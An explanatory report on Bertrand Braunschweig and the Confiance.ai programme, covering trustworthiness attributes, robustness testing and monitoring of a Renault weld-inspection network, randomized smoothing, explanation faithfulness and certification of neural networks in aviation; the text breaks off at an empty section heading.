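# Bertrand Braunschweig on trustworthy AI for safety-critical systems

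## Who is Bertrand Braunschweig, and what does he mean by trustworthy AI?

Bertrand Braunschweig is a French researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who coordinated the scientific work of Confiance.ai, a national research programme that ran from 2021 to 2024. The programme dealt with AI in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and energy installations, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. AI in such systems is trustworthy when there is evidence that it has the properties its use requires. Braunschweig holds that engineers have to build these properties into a system and then demonstrate them. He wrote much of his published work on the subject with others, and some of the most detailed material comes from colleagues in the programme who wrote without him.

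### Career

Braunschweig trained as an engineer at ENSIIE, a French school of computer science, and took a doctorate at Paris-Dauphine University. According to the OECD's profile page, *Bertrand Braunschweig*, he began as a researcher in the petroleum industry, working on AI and on system dynamics, the simulation of systems with feedback. He then led AI research at IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy research institute, where he also coordinated international projects on interoperability standards for software that models industrial processes. He therefore had experience with both heavy industry and standards long before he worked on certifying AI.

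Braunschweig was president of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence for four years. In 2006 he moved to the National Research Agency, which funds research projects, and from January 2009 he headed its information technology department. At Inria, the national institute for digital science, he directed the Rennes centre for four years and the Saclay centre from early 2016 to early 2019. In December 2018 he became coordinator of the research part of France's national AI plan. He was later in charge of scientific coordination for Confiance.ai, and held that role when he published his article *Les cinq murs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), in which trust is the first of five "walls" that AI could run into.

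### Why accuracy is not enough

A poor film recommendation is a minor annoyance, but a missed obstacle on a motorway may kill someone. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, a paper by researchers from the programme, says that AI has so far mainly delivered services whose failures remain socially and economically acceptable, and that critical systems need new engineering practices that give "justified trust".

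The older practices suit software that people write by hand. Engineers specify what a component must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. They then verify, by proof, analysis or test, that the component meets its specification. On that basis, an authority or accredited body can certify the system, formally recognising that it meets set requirements. Machine learning upsets this sequence because nobody writes the rule by which a neural network tells a pedestrian from a lamp post. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers therefore have no complete specification of "pedestrian" to check against, and no line of code to which they could trace the requirement. *Empowering the trustworthiness* (2022), an early paper from the programme, lists specification, traceability and validation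 as practices that machine learning deeply challenges.

A learned component usually comes with an accuracy figure, the share of test examples it gets right, but this figure can be misleading. For example, if a camera system inspects 10,000 parts, of which 100 are defective, and passes them all, it is 99% accurate but has found no defects. Engineers can catch this failure by also reporting recall, the share of real defects that the system finds. Both figures can still mislead if the test pictures all come from well-lit halls, or if the errors cluster in the one situation where an error is dangerous.

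For that reason, engineers assess several properties separately, which are called trustworthiness attributes. One is robustness, the ability to keep giving correct outputs when something disturbs the inputs, such as blur, glare or a dirty lens. Another is explainability, or how well a system's outputs can be explained to the people who need to understand them, such as developers, operators or accident investigators. A third is data quality. These attributes make sense only relative to an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. A crude ODD for a driving function would be "motorways, in daylight, without snow".

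In 2022, the French trade publication ActuIA reported on the programme's interviews with its industrial partners. The partners were strongly interested in AI but cautious in adopting it, mainly because they had no reliable design framework to refer to.

### What Confiance.ai was

The French state set up the programme as the technological part of a "Grand Défi", a public investment scheme for breakthrough technologies. Two other parts dealt with standards and with the evaluation of applications. The launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of 45 million euros over four years, and the then transport minister put the contribution from the state's investment programme at 30 million. The thirteen founders were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (Inria, the atomic energy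 commission CEA, and the technology institutes IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX). IRT SystemX ran the programme. The plan called for more than 300 full-time equivalents at Saclay and Toulouse.

The founders wanted to build a platform of methods and software tools for designing, validating, deploying and maintaining critical products that contain AI. They called a product "critical" if an accident, breakdown or error could have serious consequences for people or property, a slightly broader definition than one limited to death and injury. By October 2021, eleven laboratories had joined, mostly to contribute doctoral research, according to a second press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021). The first test problems ranged from collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft to forecasts of demand for liquid air. The programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI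 applications for critical systems* (2024), reports that membership eventually passed fifty. The programme did not cover generative AI, although some of its results apply there too. SystemX opened a separate project on generative AI in June 2026, which it presented in *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026).

### Three accounts of trust

Braunschweig developed his conception of trust in this setting. The earliest account is *The wall of safety for AI* (2022), which he wrote with Rodolphe Gelin, who worked at Renault, and François Terrier, who worked at the CEA. It starts from the claim that users will reject an AI system they do not trust. The paper's framing is Braunschweig's. In the abstract of a talk he gave the same year, *The five walls of Artificial Intelligence*, he introduces the same obstacles in nearly the same sentences, as "what I call the five walls of AI".

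The three authors write that trust combines technological and sociological factors. The technological factors they name are the ability to verify that a conclusion is correct, robustness to disturbances, and the handling of uncertainty. The sociological ones are validation by peers, reputation in social networks, and a label from a trusted third party. The programme's work centres on the technological factors, which all bear on safety. The sociological factors come afterwards, to complete the assessment and help adoption.

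Braunschweig and colleagues then narrow the idea further. They explain that the programme chose the word "trust" to stay open to every factor that might make AI beneficial to people, but that in practice, "at least for the first phases", readers could take "trustworthy" to mean "safe". They knew this left out a great deal. A page earlier, they take a list of "about eleven" objectives from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and name fifteen, including fairness, privacy, duty of care and environmental impact. They concede that the terms lack precise definitions and say they use them "with their inherent ambiguities" while colleagues work on a taxonomy. The reduction to safety looks more like a decision about the order of work than a theory of trust. The first year covered neural networks in applications of low criticality, for example with a human still in the loop, and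 harder cases were to follow.

In March 2023 Braunschweig was one of seven organisers of a symposium on how to assess trustworthiness, and their preface appeared the following year. In *AITA*, Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) write that judging an AI system by its accuracy percentage alone is "highly misleading". They argue that conventional software tests are also inadequate, because it is difficult even in principle to say how much of a learned component's behaviour a set of tests has covered. They give an open list of fourteen attributes of trustworthiness, including accountability, accuracy, fairness and privacy.

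Which attributes a system needs, and at what level, depends on context. The seven authors mention how critical the application is, its domain, its expected use and the people it concerns. For one of the programme's test problems, a collision-avoidance function, an engineer would want something close to proof that it never steers towards another aircraft. For another, forecasting demand for liquid air, a reliable margin of error would probably matter more. Attributes can also conflict, and the authors expect clear specifications to expose these conflicts and sometimes lead to designs that resolve them.

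The preface also says that assessment should begin when engineers define what a system must do and continue through design, sale, deployment, updates and maintenance. This matters for learned components because retraining on new data can change behaviour that earlier tests had covered, so old evidence may no longer apply. The preface's seven signatories expect full trustworthiness only where the organisations that build and use AI combine technical measures with suitable governance and processes. They also want researchers from the social sciences and humanities to help turn values into standards that an assessor can apply. The 2022 paper had gone less far in this direction, but it is hard to tell from a jointly signed preface how much of the change is Braunschweig's own.

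Braunschweig alone wrote the 2025 slides *The five walls of AI, five years later*, which sort fourteen attributes under three "dimensions of trust": technology, interactions and society. The order of the list suggests that reliability, robustness, compliance, precision, safety and security are technological; that transparency, explainability, responsibility, and monitoring and control concern the interaction between people and the system; and that fairness, privacy, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability are social.

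The social side changed meaning between 2022 and 2025. In the 2022 paper, it covered how people come to trust something, through peers' recommendations, reputation and labels. In the 2025 slides, it covers the demands society makes on the system, which an engineer can work on far more directly. Safety, which stood for all of trustworthiness in the programme's first phases, is now one of fourteen entries. None of the three accounts lists alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee.

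### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, distinct from trust, which is an attitude people have. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (2023), Mattioli, Sohier and six other researchers from Confiance.ai, not including Braunschweig, adopt an ISO definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". They treat it as something objective that an assessor estimates from evidence, while trust includes a person's subjective opinion.

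People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Drivers may rely on an assistance system that fails in heavy rain, and a sound system may sit unused because the people responsible for it are not convinced. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022), a paper about how AI systems communicate with their users, explains that people judge a system through cues rather than perceiving its attributes directly. A certificate or an explanation on a screen would be such a cue. Errors can occur in both the cue and the judgement.

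By this standard, Braunschweig's texts do not distinguish trust from trustworthiness. The 2022 paper counts both robustness (an attribute) and a third party's label (a cue) as factors of trust. The preface repeatedly uses "trust and trustworthiness" without defining either, and at one point calls for methods to "assess the trust and trustworthiness" of AI systems, as if trust were also a property of the system. The 2025 slides list properties under a heading that contains "trust", so the word there means trustworthiness.

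This looseness may come partly from French, in which the term for trustworthy AI is *IA de confiance*, literally "AI of trust". But it is common anyway. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) finds that people seem to agree that AI should be trustworthy but are much less clear about what "trust" and "trustworthiness" mean.

The confusion does little harm in most of the programme's work, since an engineer who measures robustness gets the same number whatever the property is called. It matters more with explanations. Braunschweig and colleagues describe images that highlight the part of a weld on which a Renault inspection system based its verdict. Developers can use these images as evidence when checking the model, but the images can also persuade a sceptical quality manager, and one that merely looks plausible could do that just as well. "Justified trust", the phrase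 from *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*, describes the programme's aim better because it covers both the attitude and the evidence behind it.

### Combining the attributes

Once engineers have a score for each attribute, somebody will want a single verdict. Suppose a component scores 0.9 for accuracy, explainability and data quality but 0.3 for robustness, on a scale from 0 to 1, for an average of 0.75. A second component that scores 0.75 on every attribute has the same average, but a safety engineer would not regard the two as equal, because the first is plainly failing on robustness.

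Mattioli and colleagues set out how the programme meant to handle this. They borrow from multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for choosing between options when criteria conflict. They grant that trustworthiness as a whole cannot be measured in the strict sense, since there is no physical quantity to compare with a reference. However, single attributes can be placed on a scale.

Their procedure has four steps. First, the assessors arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and elementary attributes as the leaves. The main branches are technology, interaction, ethics and trusted intermediaries such as certifiers. Braunschweig's three dimensions of 2025 resemble the first three branches. Some placements are conventional. Explainability, for example, belongs to ethics as much as to interaction, and the authors call the programme's choice arbitrary.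 Second, the assessors pick an indicator for each leaf. Third, they convert every indicator to the same scale, from 0 (the property is entirely absent) to 1 (it is fully satisfied). Fourth, they combine the results.

The conversion to numbers already involves judgement. Mattioli and colleagues give timeliness as one indicator of data quality and compute it as (1 − age / shelf life)^s, where experts set both the shelf life and the exponent s. The same six-month-old record with a shelf life of twelve months scores 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.25 when s is 2. For explainability, Mattioli and colleagues find no agreed scale.

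In the fourth step, the overall score is a function F of the individual scores. F must return 0 when all of them are 0 and 1 when all are 1, and it must never fall when one of them rises. A weighted average meets these conditions and is the usual choice. Mattioli and colleagues object that it treats the attributes as independent, so strength in one always makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. They propose the Choquet integral instead, which generalises the weighted average by giving weight to combinations of attributes as well as to single ones.

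*BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarks of quantum computers, plainly describes the version of the formula that uses only pairs of criteria. When two criteria complement each other, the formula takes the lower of their two scores. In the simplest case, every pair counts equally and F is the average of these lower scores over all pairs. Four attributes make six pairs, and for the component with the weak robustness score, three pairs give 0.9 and three give 0.3, so F is 0.6.

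| Rule for combining | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | Scores 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average of the lower score in each pair (a Choquet integral) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A weighted average could also give 0.6 if robustness carried half of the weight. But it would then give 0.6 to a component that scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.3 for every other attribute. The pairwise rule gives that component 0.3, which is the appropriate score if the attributes depend on one another.

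Even so, nobody can tell from the 0.6 that robustness has failed. A single number can help a company compare designs, but for a critical function it seems safer to require a minimum level on each attribute, whatever the total. Somebody also has to decide which attributes complement each other and how strongly, because the formula cannot determine this. In 2023 the programme's researchers described the aggregation step as "work in progress".

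A later paper, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), instead concentrates on robustness, uncertainty and monitoring, and uses tropical algebra to aggregate scores. In tropical algebra, taking the larger or the smaller of two numbers replaces adding them, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. When the smaller number is taken, "adding" 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.3, so a high score cannot compensate for a low one.

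## How can engineers test and improve an AI component?

Engineers have to score an AI component before anyone can combine the scores. The fullest example in the joint 2022 paper by Braunschweig and colleagues is a Renault system that judges chassis welds from photographs. A bad weld can endanger the people in the car. Renault chose a neural network because people who are not software experts can train one. According to the paper, which gives no figure, the network classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it. The programme took on the case to build arguments that might convince them.

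Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe the inspection station in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, a paper from the programme that Braunschweig did not co-write. An operator looks at several photographs of the same weld and marks it compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Robots do the welding and almost every weld is good, so the operator's attention is likely to drift. Renault wanted the network to make a first assessment.

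The *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a 2025 public competition built on the case, used 22,851 images, of which only 500 show a defective weld.

### Disturbing the images

The programme's engineers degraded weld photographs in controlled ways. They changed the lighting, blurred the picture as if the camera had lost focus or moved, and blacked out single pixels or whole columns to imitate a failing sensor. They then increased the disturbance and recorded how the network's accuracy changed. Braunschweig and colleagues print some of the resulting curves, but in the text they do not report accuracy figures or how much blur the network could tolerate.

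Someone also has to interpret the curves. The three authors ask which kinds of noise are relevant, what amplitude is realistic, and how the result relates to the factory's quality requirement, which only people who know the production line can answer. If the line never shakes the camera by more than a few pixels, failure under heavier motion blur hardly matters.

A second tool from the programme, AIMOS, automates this kind of test. *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, from CEA-List, a laboratory of the atomic energy commission, describes how AIMOS uses metamorphic testing, in which the tester specifies how the output should behave when the input changes. For a weld, the verdict should stay the same when the photograph is slightly blurred or overexposed. Testers don't need the correct answer for each image, which saves a lot of labelling. The laboratory used AIMOS to rank several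 weld models by stability, and Renault planned to add the software to its quality control process. A model that passes every weld, including defective ones, is perfectly stable, so engineers also need to check each model's recall.

### A guarantee: randomized smoothing

These tests cover only the disturbances that somebody thought to try. Braunschweig and colleagues also list methods that make a network more robust, some of which come with a mathematical guarantee. One of these is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee of its kind for this method.

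The method wraps a new classifier around the trained network. Engineers take an image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. They ask the network for its verdict on the noisy copy, repeat this many times with fresh noise, and take the most frequent verdict as the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this majority answer stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than

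R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that the network gives the most frequent verdict on a noisy copy, or a lower bound on it.
- pB is the probability of the second most frequent verdict, or an upper bound on it.
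- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network calls a weld good on 99% of the noisy copies and defective on 1%. Then R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. If the split were 80% to 20%, R would fall to 0.21.

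The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, which limits how much the verdicts can change. With two classes, the worst possible network has a flat boundary between them, at right angles to the change. Even with that network, the winning class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) after a change of size d, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This probability drops to one half when d equals σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is again 0.58 in the example.

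Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability. This left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying an image from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. The weld competition allows a twelfth of a second per image, according to its *FAQ*, so certification at that pace would have to be done in the laboratory.

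The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of the images right, and for 49% its answer was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, which allows larger radii, accuracy fell to 44%.

For a factory, the main limitation is that the radius allows only tiny changes when most pixels change at once, as they do when a lens is dirty or a lamp dims. A radius of 0.58 lets one pixel change by 148 of the 255 steps between black and white, or 1,000 pixels by fewer than five steps each. If every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey-scale image changes equally, each can change by only two thirds of a step.

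The certificate guarantees that the network's verdict on one photograph is stable, but that verdict can still be wrong. Engineers can compute a radius for a weld on a part the network has never seen, but if the network wrongly passes that weld and most of its noisy copies, the wrong verdict also gets a certificate.

The 2022 paper reports no results from smoothing on the welds, though the programme did work on the method. SafeAI's *Confiance.ai*, the agenda of a 2022 workshop session that Braunschweig co-chaired, lists a talk on smoothing by two SystemX researchers. The 2022 paper also names adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on examples altered to fool it, and 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does.

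When dirt or darkness degrades an image, it may be more practical to repair the image before the network receives it. Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles outdoors, and its model, trained mostly on sunny days, did much worse at night and in rain. The programme's NeuralDE library removes raindrops and snowflakes and makes night images resemble daytime ones. IRT SystemX reported in 2025 that the library halved the night-time counting error and brought accuracy above 98%. The model needed no retraining, according to IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024).

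### Checking the data

A network can learn only from the examples it gets, so engineers also examine the data. They first check coverage, meaning whether the examples span the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). The competition's weld images contain 500 defects, so coverage is thin. The organisers set aside a fifth of the data for evaluation, which leaves about 100 defective welds to test on. A model that found all 100 could still miss up to 3% of defects, at 95% confidence. If engineers split those 100 by type of weld, lighting and blur, some combinations will probably contain no defects.

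The labels may also be wrong. Renault's network learned from historical records of compliant and non-compliant welds. If operators lose concentration because nearly every weld is good, they have probably recorded some defective welds as good, and the network would learn to pass similar ones. A test set with the same mistakes would not reveal this.

Bias is harder to spot. If most photographs of defective welds came from one camera, for instance, the network could learn to recognise the camera. It would score well on test images from the same factory and fail when somebody replaced the camera.

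Braunschweig and colleagues name two tools for checking the quality and completeness of training data, Pixano from the CEA and DebiAI from SystemX. Engineers can use DebiAI to explore a dataset, look for bias and compare a model's results across contexts, such as dark and bright images. DQM, a later library from the programme, measures representativeness, diversity and coverage, and engineers can use it within DebiAI. TADkit collects more than ten methods for detecting anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings, and the programme applied them to cases from Air Liquide and Naval Group. These tools can show that a condition is rare or missing in the data, but someone then has to collect more examples of it.

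### Watching the limits in operation

A system will sometimes meet conditions outside its ODD, however good the data. Braunschweig and colleagues therefore want components that monitor themselves, which was a research goal in 2022. They ask for a definition of the ODD that is "as formal as possible", an alert when the system approaches the edge, and a mechanism that stops it once it is outside.

Kaakai and Raffi built part of such a monitor for the welds. With Renault, they picked brightness and blur, the two conditions that most affected the network's performance. To find the limits, they altered images until the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped sharply. The monitor checks each new image against these limits using simple rules.

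LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory and a partner in the programme, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image had a medium or strong disturbance. Recall is the share of such images that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Disturbance | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.90 | 0.68 |
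| Horizontal motion blur | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Too dark | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Too bright | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The monitor detected nearly all the bad images, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false, which Kaakai and Raffi accept is too many. The share of false alarms would be higher on a real line, where bad images are presumably rarer than in the test set. LNE also measured whether the monitor detected a disturbance, which is easier than detecting that the network is about to misjudge a weld.

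This first version had no early warning. Kaakai and Raffi planned two functions, one to look for odd patterns in the recent past and one to extrapolate trends into the near future, but both were still in development. They argue that one wrong verdict rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system because other safeguards catch it, but that a run of wrong verdicts is more dangerous. A lamp that fades over several weeks could produce such a run.

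"Stopping" is easy in weld inspection because the component can leave the image to the operator. In the 2025 competition, it does this by answering "unknown" when an image is outside the ODD, and it can also answer "unknown" when it is unsure. The competition's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a cost of 3,000 to passing a defective weld, 41 to answering "unknown" for a defective weld, 20 to answering "unknown" for a good weld and 0.4 to passing a good weld. Passing a weld therefore has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%. About 2.2% of the welds in the dataset are defective, so the component should pass a weld only when the image provides good evidence that the weld is sound.

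The formal definition has proved harder, even for this narrow task. The competition's announcement limits brightness to between 60 and 140 lumens, rotation to 10 degrees either way, and shifts to 100 pixels. The scoring protocol, however, rotates images by up to 30 degrees and limits shifts to 20 pixels. The FAQ defines the limits for brightness and blur as the point where a person can no longer see the weld, which a program cannot check directly. When asked about one dark photograph, the organisers called it ambiguous and placed it near the border. They chose evaluation images that people would find unambiguous, so the scores provide little information about performance near the border, where an alert would matter most.

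*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the limits engineers set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data its learned component can handle, and that people often use machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes computing the operational design domain (ODD) from data, whereas experts have traditionally written it by hand. This could capture combinations of conditions that experts overlook, such as blur that is harmless only in bright light, but the ODD would also inherit any gaps in the data.

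### Do the explanations show what the network uses?

For the quality managers, the programme also produced maps of the pixels that influenced each verdict. The 2022 paper names four methods: RISE, LIME, Occlusion and KernelSHAP. Occlusion, the simplest, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the network's confidence falls. RISE covers many random parts at once, thousands of times, and gives a pixel a high value if confidence tends to stay high when that pixel is visible.

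Braunschweig and colleagues hoped that such maps would help persuade the managers, but elsewhere in the paper they report that they analysed and tested about a dozen explanation methods and tools and found that none was a full solution.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) supports the caution. The researchers trained networks to classify brain tumours in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had extra training to keep its explanation maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The most highlighted pixel then lay inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. The maps looked better, but of three measures of faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted pixels drive the verdict, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Earlier work on the same scans had shown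 that tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. The experiment covers one dataset and one explanation method, but a network that judges welds could be using the background in the same way.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied a task closer to Renault's, classifying defect patterns on silicon wafers. They deleted pixels, starting with the most highlighted, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. A low score means confidence fell fast, as it should if those pixels mattered. Grad-CAM, a popular method that reads a network's internal feature maps, scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on three networks. A method designed for a fourth type of network scored 0.21 on that network, and RISE scored about 0.1 on all four.

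That is encouraging for the programme, which had tried RISE on the welds. However, RISE builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, so a test that also hides parts may favour it. The order of the network types also depended on the test, and it reversed when Jia and colleagues replaced the deleted pixels with blur instead of black. They conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of network, explanation method and test, and that companies should publish faithfulness measurements alongside the maps.

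An explanation method that works well on one network may not work well on another, either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including RISE, LIME and Occlusion, on eight networks. Rankings from older convolutional networks did not reliably hold for newer transformers. If Renault changed its network, it would have to check its explanations again.

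The maps are still useful for finding faults, because a map that highlights the background gives engineers a good reason to investigate. A map that highlights the weld is much weaker evidence that the network works properly. The competition's announcement listed explainability among the criteria, but the final formula in the scoring protocol has no term for it.

### Making the case to the quality managers

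A quality manager who receives curves, certificates, data reports and maps still needs to know what they show together. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project* explains that the programme adopted assurance cases for this purpose. Engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They might break "The system is safe to use at this station" into claims about missed defects, blurred images and what happens when the component returns "unknown". This makes a missing test visible, because the claim it should support has no evidence.

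By 2024, the weld case had become the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method. IRT SystemX described the quality managers' reluctance, especially over critical welds, but did not report that they had changed their minds. According to the competition's 2025 announcement, a human operator still inspected every weld because of the legal responsibility for users' safety. The aim was now to reduce the number of inspections.

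### Components that nobody can open

Renault could show the programme its network and its data, but manufacturers buy many components ready-made. Braunschweig and colleagues give the example of smart cameras in cars, where the camera makers do not disclose the source code, the training data or the development methods.

Several of the methods still work when the component is closed. Engineers can disturb its inputs and record its outputs. RISE and Occlusion work if the component reports confidence scores, because they need only those scores and the images. Kaakai and Raffi's monitor already treated Renault's network as a black box. Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the network, but the network usually has to be trained on noisy images to do well on them, and the buyer cannot retrain it. The buyer also cannot check the coverage or labels of the training data, and can only build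 a separate test set.

The three authors expected to offer less for components bought from a supplier. They thought the programme would mostly produce "the good questions to ask to the supplier" rather than tools to answer them. The buyer has to state clearly what the component must demonstrate and which kind of validation would be decisive.

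## What would it take to certify AI in aircraft, cars and energy systems?

Braunschweig and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper that Confiance.ai would supply methods and tools for companies to certify their own systems, rather than certify products itself. Some partners could not share their data or designs, so they planned to apply the methods in-house. The three authors thought these confidential cases would be almost more useful than the shared ones, because they would show whether the methods worked on problems they had not been designed for. If a partner qualified its system internally, that would count as a success for the programme.

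The programme planned to start with applications of low criticality in 2021 and reach high criticality by 2024, according to its slides, *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021). But the partners' AI functions were often prototypes or still in development, and Braunschweig and colleagues did not expect companies to put them into critical systems soon. They thought the major challenge would be to connect the safety requirements of a whole system with the technical solution for a single component.

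### Why testing is not enough

Safety requirements in aviation can be numerical. For example, under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, the probability of a catastrophic failure should be of the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low. If failures occur at a constant rate p per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT), which falls to 5% when pT equals ln 20, or about 3. Engineers who have seen no failure in 3/p hours can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. For a rate of one in a billion, they need three billion hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network would in principle restart the count.

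Simulation is much faster. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, prepared for EASA, describes tests of a new collision-avoidance system for airliners in simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The encounters came from a statistical model based on some 12 million flight hours of European radar data, so the results depend on the accuracy of that model, which may omit situations too rare to occur in those hours.

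An independent backup also reduces the amount of testing a network needs. If the backup catches 999 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, the network can be allowed one such error per million hours, and three million hours of testing would be enough. Engineers then have to show that the backup is independent and does not fail in the same situations as the network.

For conventional software, aviation authorities mostly rely on a disciplined development process rather than a measured failure rate. How strict the process must be depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, describes certification as the evaluation of an argument that a system complies with the regulations, and the accepted way to make that argument is to follow mature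 standards. The existing standards cover systems, software and hardware, but not the way a network learns, so developers of learned components cannot simply follow them in place of testing.

François Terrier, one of Braunschweig's two co-authors, puts more hope in formal methods, which use mathematical proof. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) calls tests fundamental but unsatisfactory, partly because the number of possible situations is enormous. In 1979, prominent computer scientists predicted that formal program verification was bound to fail, yet certification processes in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power now recommend it. How useful a proof is for a learned component depends mainly on whether anyone has stated mathematically what the component should do.

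### Aircraft: a network in place of a table

Airbus gave the programme a problem for which such a statement exists. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to select one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers computed the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for verifying neural networks, the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while networks that approximate it need less than 3 megabytes. Current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes.

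Braunschweig and colleagues list the Airbus case but report no results for it. Other work on the same problem provides evidence about what verification can achieve.

Each unit in the networks outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on when it is positive. Once a solver has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and the solver can check whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex postpones deciding whether a unit is on or off until the search requires it. This was enough to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. One such property might be that the network never returns "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead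 and approaching. However, the computing time grows exponentially with network size.

Ten proven properties are not enough to show that an aircraft is safe, because the aircraft moves after each instruction and the network then receives a new situation. A proof that no collision can happen has to follow this loop from every possible starting position. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), no such proof existed for the ACAS Xu networks. Other researchers have proved properties of the full loop for simplified, open-source versions, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods that found none both complete and able to handle large problems.

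With a "safety net", engineers don't have to prove the network right everywhere. They compare the network with the table across the whole input space and store the table's entries wherever their outputs might differ. In flight, a check module uses the table's answer if the current situation falls inside a stored region, and the network's answer otherwise. The combined system then matches the table throughout the range the engineers have checked.

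The first safety net covered only horizontal turns at fixed speeds. In one version, a network of about 122 megabytes agreed with the table 95.4% of the time, and the stored exceptions added 162 kilobytes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified systems, one horizontal and one vertical. Their networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. With the exceptions included, the horizontal system was almost a thousand times smaller than its original table, and the vertical one was more than ten times smaller.

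They checked every point on the table's grid, so the result is exact at those points, but it gives no guarantee for values in between. The earlier version covered those values because its designers had verified continuous regions. Scale is another obstacle, since the tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the simplified ones.

The method also requires an existing table of the right answers for every situation. The network only compresses this table, whereas most companies want machine learning for situations where no such table exists. Any mistake in the table would carry over into the combined system.

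Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, arranged evidence about ACAS Xu into an assurance case that follows a draft of the aviation industry's future standard. They stress that it is their own reading of the draft, and that parts of it may have to change. Gauffriau was one of two Airbus members of a research group on certifying machine learning that Pagetti (2023) presented in *CertifAI*.

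### The state of the aviation rules

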